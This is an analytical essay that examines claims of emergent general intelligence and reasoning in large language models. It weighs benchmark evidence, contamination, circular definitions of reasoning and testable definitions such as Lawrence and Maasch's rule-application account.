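# Claims of emergent general intelligence in large language models: what the evidence would need to show

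## The claim, its history and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2020, some researchers and company executives have argued that these models, once they were large enough, began to show general intelligence that nobody had designed into them. Such intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Critics answer that many of these arguments rest on striking examples and undefined terms. The two sides agree on much of what the models can do but disagree about what it implies. Part of that disagreement stems from how developers make language models.

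### How developers make a language model

A language model starts as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, set at random. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error, called the loss, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is one bit if p was a half and about ten bits if p was one in a thousand. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and the process repeats over the whole collection. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) remark in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people were surprised that this procedure produced grammar, computer code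 and factual recall.

Scaling a language model mainly means increasing the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the size of the training data (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). As these grow, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve does not predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do, and talk of emergence began with this limitation.

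GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It drew attention to few-shot or in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A user types a few English words, each followed by its French translation, then one more English word, and the model continues with the French. The examples change only the model's input, not its parameters. It is unclear whether "learning" is the right word. The model may work out a new task from the examples, or the examples may only indicate which of many tasks, already common in the training text, the user wants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 left both possibilities open in a footnote, as the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you*.

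After this first stage, pre-training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Reasoning models grew out of a way of writing prompts. Wei and colleagues describe how users got better answers to multi-step problems by guiding large models to produce intermediate steps before the final answer. A reasoning model learns to write such steps without a special prompt in an additional stage of training. It makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. On the launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

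The extra training stage complicates any claim that a model's abilities emerged without being built in. In 2020 one could say that GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text. That is not true of a reasoning model, because its developers also chose difficult problems and rewarded it for solving them. It would still be interesting if the model's skill at mathematics exceeded what they expected or carried over to subjects they had not rewarded, but the fact that it has the skill is only weak evidence that the skill emerged on its own.

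### Three claims in one

"Emergent general intelligence" packs three claims into a phrase, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about scale is that abilities appear as models grow, without anyone building them in. Testing it requires models that differ in little but size, and some knowledge of what their training contained and rewarded. The claim about reasoning is that these abilities include reasoning, rather than, for example, only recall of similar problems. Test scores alone cannot distinguish the two, since both can produce the same correct answer. Researchers have to change the problems in ways that would make recall insufficient, or examine what happens inside the network. The claim about general intelligence is that the abilities together amount to general intelligence. Testing it requires a definition, a threshold and results across the full range of tasks the definition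 covers.

Someone can accept the claim about scale and reject the claim about general intelligence. Suppose a large model can add three-digit numbers, unscramble anagrams and transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, although smaller versions could not and the developers did not aim for any of these abilities. Someone could accept all of this and still think the model has only a collection of separate, narrow skills.

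Krakauer and colleagues take roughly this view. They would not call a calculator intelligent, although it contains many efficient procedures, because it cannot draw analogies between them or turn one into another with a small change. A gifted mathematician is often a rather poor calculator but can explain a great deal with a few ideas. Their example from physics is the inverse square law, a single concept that applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. They argue that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven. Models have become much more capable since they published this in September 2025, but that does not refute their argument, which already allows for greater capability. Evidence that a model solves many different problems using a few shared ideas would count against their conclusion.

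Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, starts from similar facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. He treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions, Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. On this view, the first large language models were already general although they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman performance. Predicting text takes wide knowledge of the world, so a system that does it well can attempt an open-ended range of requests. By this standard, AGI arrived years ago, at a modest level. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, expects a general intelligence to learn better than a person while having read far less, and current models fall well short of that standard. The two could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is general,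 because Agüera y Arcas uses "general" to mean breadth and Bach uses it to mean efficient learning.

Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean consciousness, which is a different subject. Solving every problem that a person can would not show whether a model feels anything, and an animal can suffer without solving any of those problems. Tests of problem-solving also do not show whether anyone owes a model moral consideration, which is a further question.

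### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

The argument in its present form began with GPT-3. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) took the model's ability to learn from examples as a sign that intelligence may be little more than simple networks and simple learning rules at sufficient scale. Branwen used arithmetic to illustrate a possible mechanism. A network can store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so memorising is easier when the body of text is small. A collection the size of the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so past some point the procedure itself becomes the simplest way to predict the text correctly. The same pressure, acting on every regularity in the text, would favour increasingly abstract procedures. Branwen offered this as a conjecture about a question that specialists still debated,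 and GPT-3's behaviour was consistent with it but did not establish it.

The essay by nost, written in July 2021, is a useful reply to the enthusiasts because it first sets out their argument in steps. They argue that more computation and data will keep lowering the loss, which might fall until only the true randomness of text remains. A model at that floor, they say, would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting the next line of an advanced textbook requires command of its subject. They also expect the gains to come quickly enough to matter. The author accepts everything except the claim about speed. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, an earlier network one five-hundredth of its size that had been trained on each task in the ordinary way. Apparently, much smaller networks already had many of the abilities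 that people credited to GPT-3's scale. The comparison is not quite even, because BERT-Large was usually trained on more examples of each task than GPT-3 was given. The author published the essay as an unfinished draft that November and by then no longer stood by all of it.

In the essay, nost predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning, but that this would lead to little. It has in fact led to a good deal. The distinction between text that sounds like reasoning and text that results from reasoning still holds, however, and much of the later criticism depends on it.

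In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which became the standard definition in machine learning. In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which reported early signs of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. The same year Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in an essay that AGI had already arrived. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued much the same in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*.

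Company leaders later made the claim too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He did not say which definition he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that a machine could pass or fail. Later in the interview, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

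OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI did not formally claim to have met this definition in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

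On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on the social network X and wrote, "AGI has arrived" (quoted by PYMNTS in *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips. Huang had already announced AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's test on that occasion was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang did not mention the test in his September post, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted by Forrester in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

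The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticised Brockman's and Huang's statements for not naming a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that the field has no generally accepted test to use instead. The two men could still be right, but without a stated standard, no result from Astra could count against their claims. Their announcements therefore add nothing to the evidence from the model's own performance.

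Language models of late 2026 solve problems that are hard for experts, including mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, which the AGI Society relayed while the proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore better evidence about language models in general than about Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were praising. Sceptics about AGI do not generally deny that the models are this capable. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' abilities to exceed human ones, much as calculators have long done in arithmetic. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg interviewed,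 called the models "astounding" and in the same sentence denied that they are AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult.

### Terms for judging a test

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It works much like a school exam and can go wrong in the same ways.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. If a teacher tests arithmetic with long word problems, a pupil who adds perfectly but reads slowly will do badly. Even if the marking is accurate, it would be wrong to conclude that the pupil is poor at arithmetic, because the mark partly reflects reading. The same worry applies to tests of AI. "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about," the computer scientist Amelia Hardy told Science News, in *As AI advances,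 the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025).

An operational definition specifies what to measure and which result would count against the claim. In Brockman's retelling, Turing proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. This definition is operational because a machine can clearly fail it, though it may be a bad definition, since fluent conversation might not require much intelligence. "Generally smarter than humans" is not operational until someone specifies the tasks, the humans used for comparison and the margin.

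Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than ability, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a score is contaminated. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data while developing the model. Access does not prove that any of the problems were in the training data, but it left both memory and mathematical ability as possible explanations for the score.

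The second of those ways is a rival explanation, which accounts for the same result without the ability in question. Evidence for a claim is strong if it would be unlikely were the rival explanations true. For example, o3 also did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. Each item shows a few grids of coloured squares that change according to an unstated rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. Some researchers took the score for a breakthrough in flexible reasoning, but Science News reports two rival explanations. With enough computing power, a model might generate a great many candidate grids and pick the one that fits best, and o3's most expensive setting did cost about $3,000 per task. Or the earlier models might have failed mainly because they could not read the pictures. José Hernández-Orallo,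 a computer scientist in Valencia, supported this explanation by noting that earlier language models had already solved similar puzzles with high accuracy when researchers described the grids in words.

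## How defining reasoning by its appearance makes the argument circular

Rival explanations are especially hard to rule out when the claim is that language models reason. A model produces text, and text is also how people often recognise reasoning in one another. Many arguments for machine reasoning therefore have this form:

1. The model's output reads like reasoning. It sets out steps, and each step seems to follow from the one before.
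2. Reasoning is whatever produces output that reads like this.
3. Therefore the model reasons.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the third. Statement 1 is easy to check, and hardly anyone disputes it. Statement 2 assumes the point in dispute. People who doubt that models reason doubt that text of this kind always comes from reasoning, but statement 2 makes that true by definition. Under that definition, statement 3 only repeats statement 1 in other words.

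The second premise is usually built into a definition and rarely stated outright. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes a model's reasoning as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M receives a prompt x and a context C, and returns an answer A together with T, the "intermediate reasoning process". But the formula requires only that M output two pieces of text. A program that found a worked solution in a file and printed it would also satisfy the formula. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), Bertram Højer traces the word "reasoning" through a series of influential papers and argues that its use has come to depend on the format of a model's output instead of on any logical process.

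People also rely on this premise in conversation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. For *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether anything outside the model's own chain of thought had helped. Bubeck replied that OpenAI had released the chain of thought, that "you can just go and look at it", and that the model reasons as a human would. OpenAI had in fact released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary is weak evidence about how the model works. The proof is much better evidence, because there was no existing solution for the model to copy.

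### A program called UNDERSTAND

AI researchers had this trouble long before language models existed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics" (McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*). A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and is the person most likely to be misled. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, McDermott recommends calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admits to making the three mistakes that the paper mocks.

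"Chain of thought" is a name of this kind. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, acknowledged that the text their model wrote could equally be seen as a solution. They preferred "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process, but said they were leaving open whether the network was actually reasoning. The title omits that reservation, as LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. The same vocabulary appears in later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The closest modern relative of UNDERSTAND may be a software setting in the Qwen 3 models that is named after thinking and makes their responses longer and more elaborate when a user switches it on.

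LaCroix and colleagues think the ambiguity is useful to people who write this way. The everyday sense of "reasoning" impresses readers, and when someone objects, the writer can appeal to a technical sense in which the word only means producing intermediate text. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting". It does not require an intent to deceive, since a writer can sincerely mean one sense while most readers understand the other.

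Under McDermott's remedy, the intermediate text would be called G0034. The main result of the 2022 paper would then be that the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, when the examples in the prompt contained G0034 as well as answers. That result is still striking and still needs an explanation. Reasoning is one candidate. The paper also tested others, for instance by having a model print a row of dots in place of the steps, which did not help. Renaming the text removes only the impression that the explanation is already known. Likewise, "reasoning model" is a convenient label for a model that has had a certain kind of training, but it is not evidence of what the training achieved.

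### Three faults that share a name

Critics tend to call all such arguments circular, but the word covers three separate faults, and curing one does not cure the others.

If reasoning is defined by the text it produces, every model that writes the right sort of text counts as reasoning. More experiments cannot fix this, because the fault is in the definition. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) uses the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning mechanism inside. The definition in statement 2 makes such a system impossible. Perhaps no actual model is a reasoning zombie, but that should be investigated rather than assumed in the definition.

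Testing a system for a signal it was trained to produce can spoil the evidence, even when the definition of reasoning is sound. Eryk Salvaggio raises this objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), responding to a *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues that declared AGI already here. Salvaggio argues that AI companies have made the outward signs of thought a design goal, so it is circular to judge the product by those signs. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes a common training method that illustrates the problem. People rank a model's solutions by quality and logical coherence, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the model until the second network gives it high scores. A model trained this way will write text that strikes people as coherent, whether or not anything like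 reasoning produced it.

Salvaggio overstates the case by calling language models systems built for "the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", meaning people who judge a mind by what it does. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction, and much of the later training rewards answers that a program has checked. Training a model to produce a sign of an ability also does not always make that sign unreliable. Developers train models to write code that runs, and when a model's code runs on a new task, the task is done. Salvaggio accepts this, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that codes. The sign's reliability seems to depend on whether producing it is easier than having the ability. Sounding coherent is much easier than being right. There may be no such shortcut to a correct proof of a new theorem, or at least nobody has described one.

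Concluding that a model reasons because it passed a test is a logical error, even when reasoning is carefully defined and nobody trained the model for the test. The argument is that if the model reasons, it will pass; it passed; so it reasons. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The conclusion does not follow because the model could have passed in another way, such as by having access to the answers. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, compares the error to inferring who took the cookies from an empty cookie jar.

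Roitblat applies this argument to Winogrande, a test of common sense. It is based on an older test with sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which the model has to say who "they" are. A model might choose correctly without the common sense that the designers thought necessary, simply because "feared" occurs more often near "councilmen" than near "demonstrators". Ten models had scored above 85 per cent, but the scores do not show whether any of them used common sense or word associations. For ARC-AGI, the test with coloured grids, Roitblat imagines a different shortcut. A program generates the possible patterns, people label each one with the transformations it could illustrate, and the model learns the labels. The model would then score well even though people had done all the abstraction. Roitblat offers no evidence that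 a developer ever did this, but the argument depends only on the score being unable to rule it out.

Roitblat's further claim that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a success goes too far. A success does not establish its cause with certainty, but effects rarely do, and scientists still infer causes from them. Crumbs on one child's shirt do not prove that this child emptied the cookie jar, but they make that explanation more likely than the others.

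### How much a fluent explanation is worth

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it is if the model reasons and how likely it is if the model only imitates reasoning. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model reasons after seeing the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose someone starts undecided, with even odds. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

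| Result | Probability if the model reasons | Probability if it imitates | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it reasons, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes a fluent explanation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 53% |
| It passes a stricter test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | about 89% |
| It fails the stricter test | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 0.22 | about 18% |

The first row comes from 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), which is about 0.53. A fluent explanation raises belief that the model reasons by only three percentage points, because one would expect it from a good imitator as well as from a model that reasons. The stricter test changes belief a lot, whether the model passes or fails. A model that reasons is a little less likely to pass this test than to write a fluent explanation, but the test is informative because an imitator would probably fail it.

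Collecting more fluent explanations adds little evidence because they are not independent. A model that can imitate one good explanation can very likely imitate the next nine, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Ten independent explanations would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which would raise belief to 76 per cent.

The argument depends mostly on the figure of 0.1 in the second row. A researcher has to justify it, for example by showing that the problems are new and that familiar patterns lead to wrong answers on them. If the problems turned out to have been in the training data, an imitator's chance of passing might be 0.7, and the same pass would put belief back at 53 per cent.

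The table also shows where the faults lie. People who affirm the consequent look only at the probability in the "reasons" column. Training a model to sound coherent raises the probability of a fluent explanation in the "imitates" column. Defining reasoning by its output removes the "imitates" column, because a model that imitates reasoning would then count as one that reasons.

### Denial that no result could change

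Bayes' rule applies to sceptics too. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that language models reason. With the same invented numbers, a pass on the stricter test should raise that estimate to about 30 per cent, and a pass on a second, independent test of the same strength should raise it to about 77 per cent. The sceptic can reasonably remain doubtful after the first pass, but staying at 5 per cent is unreasonable unless they can explain why an imitator would have passed as well.

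Some critics do not seem to change their view whatever the evidence. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who works on insect cognition, describes this pattern in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026). A critic decides in advance that a certain kind of thing cannot have a certain ability. When the thing does what would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic accepts the performance but reclassifies it as imitation, contamination or surface pattern. Each of these explanations can be right in a particular case, but the reasoning becomes a trap when the critic would give the same explanation whatever happened. Such a critic gives each possible result the same probability in both columns of the table, so the ratio is always 1 and the critic's belief never changes.

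Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians had questioned her and attested that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but could not produce a poet, and he dismissed the poems as beneath criticism. It is hard to say what she could have written to change his mind. Gilestro compares only the form of the error and says explicitly that the wrongs are not comparable. The example shows that people do reason this way and can be badly wrong, but it cannot show that today's sceptics about language models are wrong.

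Gilestro's modern example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires handling meanings, and language models handle only the form of text, so they have no intelligence. This is the mirror image of the argument at the start of this section. Once someone accepts both premises, nothing a model does can affect the conclusion, and Gilestro finds no place in Floridi's work where he states what observation would show that a model does handle meanings. Gilestro would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender did so. The same question applies to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), which attributes to language models a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance", abduction being inference to the best explanation. That description may be accurate, but testing it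 requires an account of what a model that really performed abduction would do differently.

An online discussion from 2020 shows how a sceptic can fall into this trap. Alex Turner had questioned GPT-3 through a text-adventure game, asking, for instance, where a bullet would go if fired straight up in a world without gravity (Turner (2020), in *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*). Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether the answers showed reasoning. One commenter, a sceptic until recently, recalled thinking each time GPT-3 managed a task that it was not real reasoning and that pattern-matching would be enough, then thinking the same about the next, more impressive task. The commenter came to see that, without a clear idea of what reasoning was, "I could keep raising the bar in my head". The commenter then asked the remaining doubters to name the simplest problem that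 would distinguish reasoning from pattern-matching, and to commit to changing their minds if GPT-3 solved it.

The doubter first answered that an AI should pass the Turing test with competent judges. The former sceptic called this an evasion, because the judges would choose the questions and anyone could complain afterwards that they had asked the wrong ones. When pressed further, the doubter proposed much more definite tests. An AI could play the game Snake perfectly on randomly generated maps it has not trained on, or solve unseen levels of a puzzle game in less than ten times the average human time. These are odd tests for a language model, but a system can clearly fail them.

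Believers on the same forum also explained away bad results. One reader prompted GPT-3 with a small logic lesson about two invented words, "blarg" and "schminky", and took the first reply as a sign of total understanding. When several further attempts produced nonsense, the reader concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human. No answer could count against this claim, because the reader took good answers as evidence of ability and dismissed bad ones as an act.

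Gilestro puts three conditions on any criterion a sceptic proposes. It must be operational, so that someone could run the test. It must be consistent, so that a human or an animal who met it would also count as intelligent. And the sceptic must fix it before the results arrive and agree to be bound by it. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about hypotheses that sceptics revise after each new success, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Believers should accept the same conditions, for the reason the blarg example illustrates.

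Consistency, the condition that needs the most care, requires the same definition of reasoning for people and models, but the same score need not be equally good evidence of reasoning in both. Nobody suspects that a student who passes a law exam has memorised most of the past papers on the internet. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises a student's SAT score by 115 points, and observes that language models have access to far more practice material than anyone could memorise in 20 hours. A critic can therefore hold people and models to the same standard of reasoning and still ask for a different test, because the rival explanations for their scores differ.

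A criterion fixed in advance can still be revised. The doubter in the LessWrong discussion said that people had once been sure that beating the world chess champion would be a definitive sign of intelligence, but changed their minds after IBM's Deep Blue did it. Gilestro lists chess among the goalposts that moved. But people had also learned that a program can play superb chess by searching a tree of moves and countermoves, so the test had been a poor one for general intelligence. Gilestro allows that a single revision based on such a discovery about the program's method can be reasonable, but objects when critics revise the test after every success without any such discovery.

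Many sceptics pass Gilestro's test. A sceptic who says that a model's words have no connection to perception and action is making an empirical claim if they name a result that would show such a connection. Roitblat also made an empirical claim when he predicted in 2025 that current models would not solve "insight problems", which require a new way of seeing the problem, unless the answer was already known. The unit distance proof and the mathematics that has followed it count heavily against that prediction, but it still contributed more to the debate than an unfalsifiable claim would have.

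### When "reasoning is what it does" is a fair definition

Functionalists can reply to the charge of circularity by comparing reasoning to addition. We say a calculator adds if it gets the sums right, without asking whether it merely simulates adding. Perhaps reasoning is similar, and a system that imitates it well enough is reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie defend this view. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think it can be "purely behavioral". They argue that people learn much of their reasoning by copying others and often use rules of thumb without grasping the principle behind them. They concede that language models lack understanding and that their reasoning is brittle, but claim that many reasoning tasks don't need understanding.

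The comparison with a calculator also shows when a functional definition is legitimate. Mathematicians had settled what counts as a correct sum before anyone built a calculator, and a calculator can get sums wrong. A toy that displayed plausible random numbers would look as if it were adding, but it would not be. The definition of adding therefore does not depend on how the output looks, and a test could show that a machine does not add. A functional definition of reasoning that meets both conditions is a fair stipulation and is not circular, though people may prefer another meaning for the word.

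Højer supplies a candidate criterion for reasoning, though for a different purpose. Here κ(· | x) denotes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token after a text x, and t is any change to x that preserves its logic, such as different names or a different order of the premises. The first measure is the total variation distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)), which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 in one version of a puzzle and 0.60 in a version that differs only in the names, the distance is at least 0.38. The second measure applies when a conclusion y follows from x by some rule of inference. The model should then give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ close to zero, and should continue to do so when the wording changes. A functionalist could stipulate that a model reasons,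 over a stated range of problems, if the distance and δ both stay below some threshold, which is a test any model could fail.

Højer rejects this use of the measures, arguing that low numbers would show only that the model's predictions are stable. Højer's reason is that nothing in the training enforces logic, so any consistency comes from regularities in the data. This is a fair warning about how far the consistency might extend beyond the data. But the argument becomes circular in the way Gilestro describes if it is used to withhold the word "reasoning" whatever the numbers are.

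Kempt and Lavie's argument becomes circular at one point. They observe that reasoning models appear to do what thinking through a problem typically looks like, and say that, without further information about the system, one could classify this as some kind of reasoning, which repeats statement 2. The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" does not help much, because it gives no way to tell such a capacity from retrieval. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he suspects the models perform "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern-matching and reasoning but closer to pattern-matching. Kempt and Lavie make a stronger argument when they say that a model can use its own text as a scaffold, find its mistakes and reach answers that it could not reach in one step. A model might fail to do any of these things, so researchers can test the claim by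 altering or removing the text.

A functional definition also has to cover more than the cases already tested. Otherwise it would count the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, as reasoning. Anyone who stipulates a meaning also has to keep to it. If "reasoning" means reliably solving unfamiliar problems that take several steps, then passing enough of them establishes that a model reasons, but not that it works the way a person does or that its trace is faithful. The practice that LaCroix and colleagues describe begins when someone presents proof of the modest claim as proof of the larger one.

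Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing how they do it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered in the same article that people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust a model when its results are hard to check. A functionalist has reason to agree with Mitchell, because what a model can do includes how well it handles unfamiliar problems, and a model that only recalls solutions will do much worse on those than one that applies a general procedure.

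## Definitions of reasoning and general intelligence precise enough to test

If we want a model to get the right answer for the right reason, we need a definition of reasoning that covers how a system reaches its answers. Rachel Lawrence of Microsoft Research and Jacqueline Maasch of Cornell Tech, who coined the term "reasoning zombie", have written one. Most definitions of general intelligence, by contrast, consider only what a system can do or how efficiently it learns.

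### Reasoning as the exact application of rules

Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as a process that repeatedly applies rules to prior beliefs and current evidence to produce new beliefs. They write the reasoner's state at step t as

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

where Bₜ stands for the beliefs (the conclusions so far), Eₜ for the evidence received from outside, and Rₜ for the available rules. The next belief is Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where r is one of the rules in Rₜ. Some rules act on the rule set itself, so the definition allows for a system that learns new rules as it goes.

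Suppose the evidence consists of three statements: (a) the river has flooded; (b) if the river has flooded, the bridge is closed; (c) if the bridge is closed, the ferry runs. The only rule is modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q".

| Step | Modus ponens applied to | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | none |
| 1 | (a) and (b) | the bridge is closed |
| 2 | "the bridge is closed" and (c) | the bridge is closed; the ferry runs |

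Both steps are valid in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, because each new belief comes from applying a rule in the set to the contents of the previous state. The steps are also sound if the three statements are true. If the river has not flooded, the deduction is still valid but not sound.

A reasoning zombie might also answer that the ferry runs, because texts about floods often mention ferries. To expose it, a researcher could change (c) to "if the bridge is closed, the ferry stays in port". A system that applies modus ponens will change its answer, but one that relies on association may not. A perfect zombie would get every such variation right, and Lawrence and Maasch regard it as purely theoretical. They argue that imperfect zombies already exist and that researchers can often use experiments to distinguish them from reasoners. The version they presented at a conference in July 2026, *What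 is AI reasoning?*, kept the formal definition but referred to "superficial emulation" instead of zombies.

A claim that a system follows certain rules is easy to refute once the rules are named. The system has to execute each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes", so a model fails if it handles the ferry example correctly but makes mistakes when the same statements contain invented words. Confirming the claim is harder, because no number of correct answers proves that the system applied the rule each time. Lawrence and Maasch therefore ask researchers to prove that each new belief comes from a rule or, if they can't, to offer a hypothesis about where it comes from.

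The definition is much more permissive about which rules count. One of their examples is a next-token predictor that counts how often each word follows another in a collection of text and always outputs the most frequent next word. Under the definition, its latest word is its current belief, the opening words are its evidence, and the formulas for counting and choosing are its rules. It applies these rules exactly, so it reasons validly even when the sentence it produces is false. They acknowledge that a program that answers "4" to every question also qualifies.

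This makes it hard to call any language model a zombie without saying more. Its network carries out a fixed series of calculations, so the model could be reasoning validly about which token comes next even if it isn't reasoning about ferries at all. Lawrence and Maasch therefore require researchers to state which rules matter for a task and show that the system follows them. Otherwise the definition excludes almost nothing. Meeting this requirement lets people investigate whether a model applies modus ponens instead of arguing about whether it reasons.

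Requiring exactness may have the opposite problem of excluding too much. People misapply rules they know, for example by forgetting to carry a digit, and concluding that they were not reasoning would be odd. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about reasoning in people or animals. But Gilestro's consistency condition requires the same definition for people and machines, and few people would meet this one. A looser version could allow a small error rate, like the δ in Højer's measure, though someone would have to choose the rate.

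Lawrence and Maasch also answer two broader objections. Some researchers think that rule-based AI has already failed, and they often cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods that exploit more computing power beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Lawrence and Maasch reply that a system can learn rules from data, so nobody has to write them by hand. They also deny that rule-based AI has failed, and point to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

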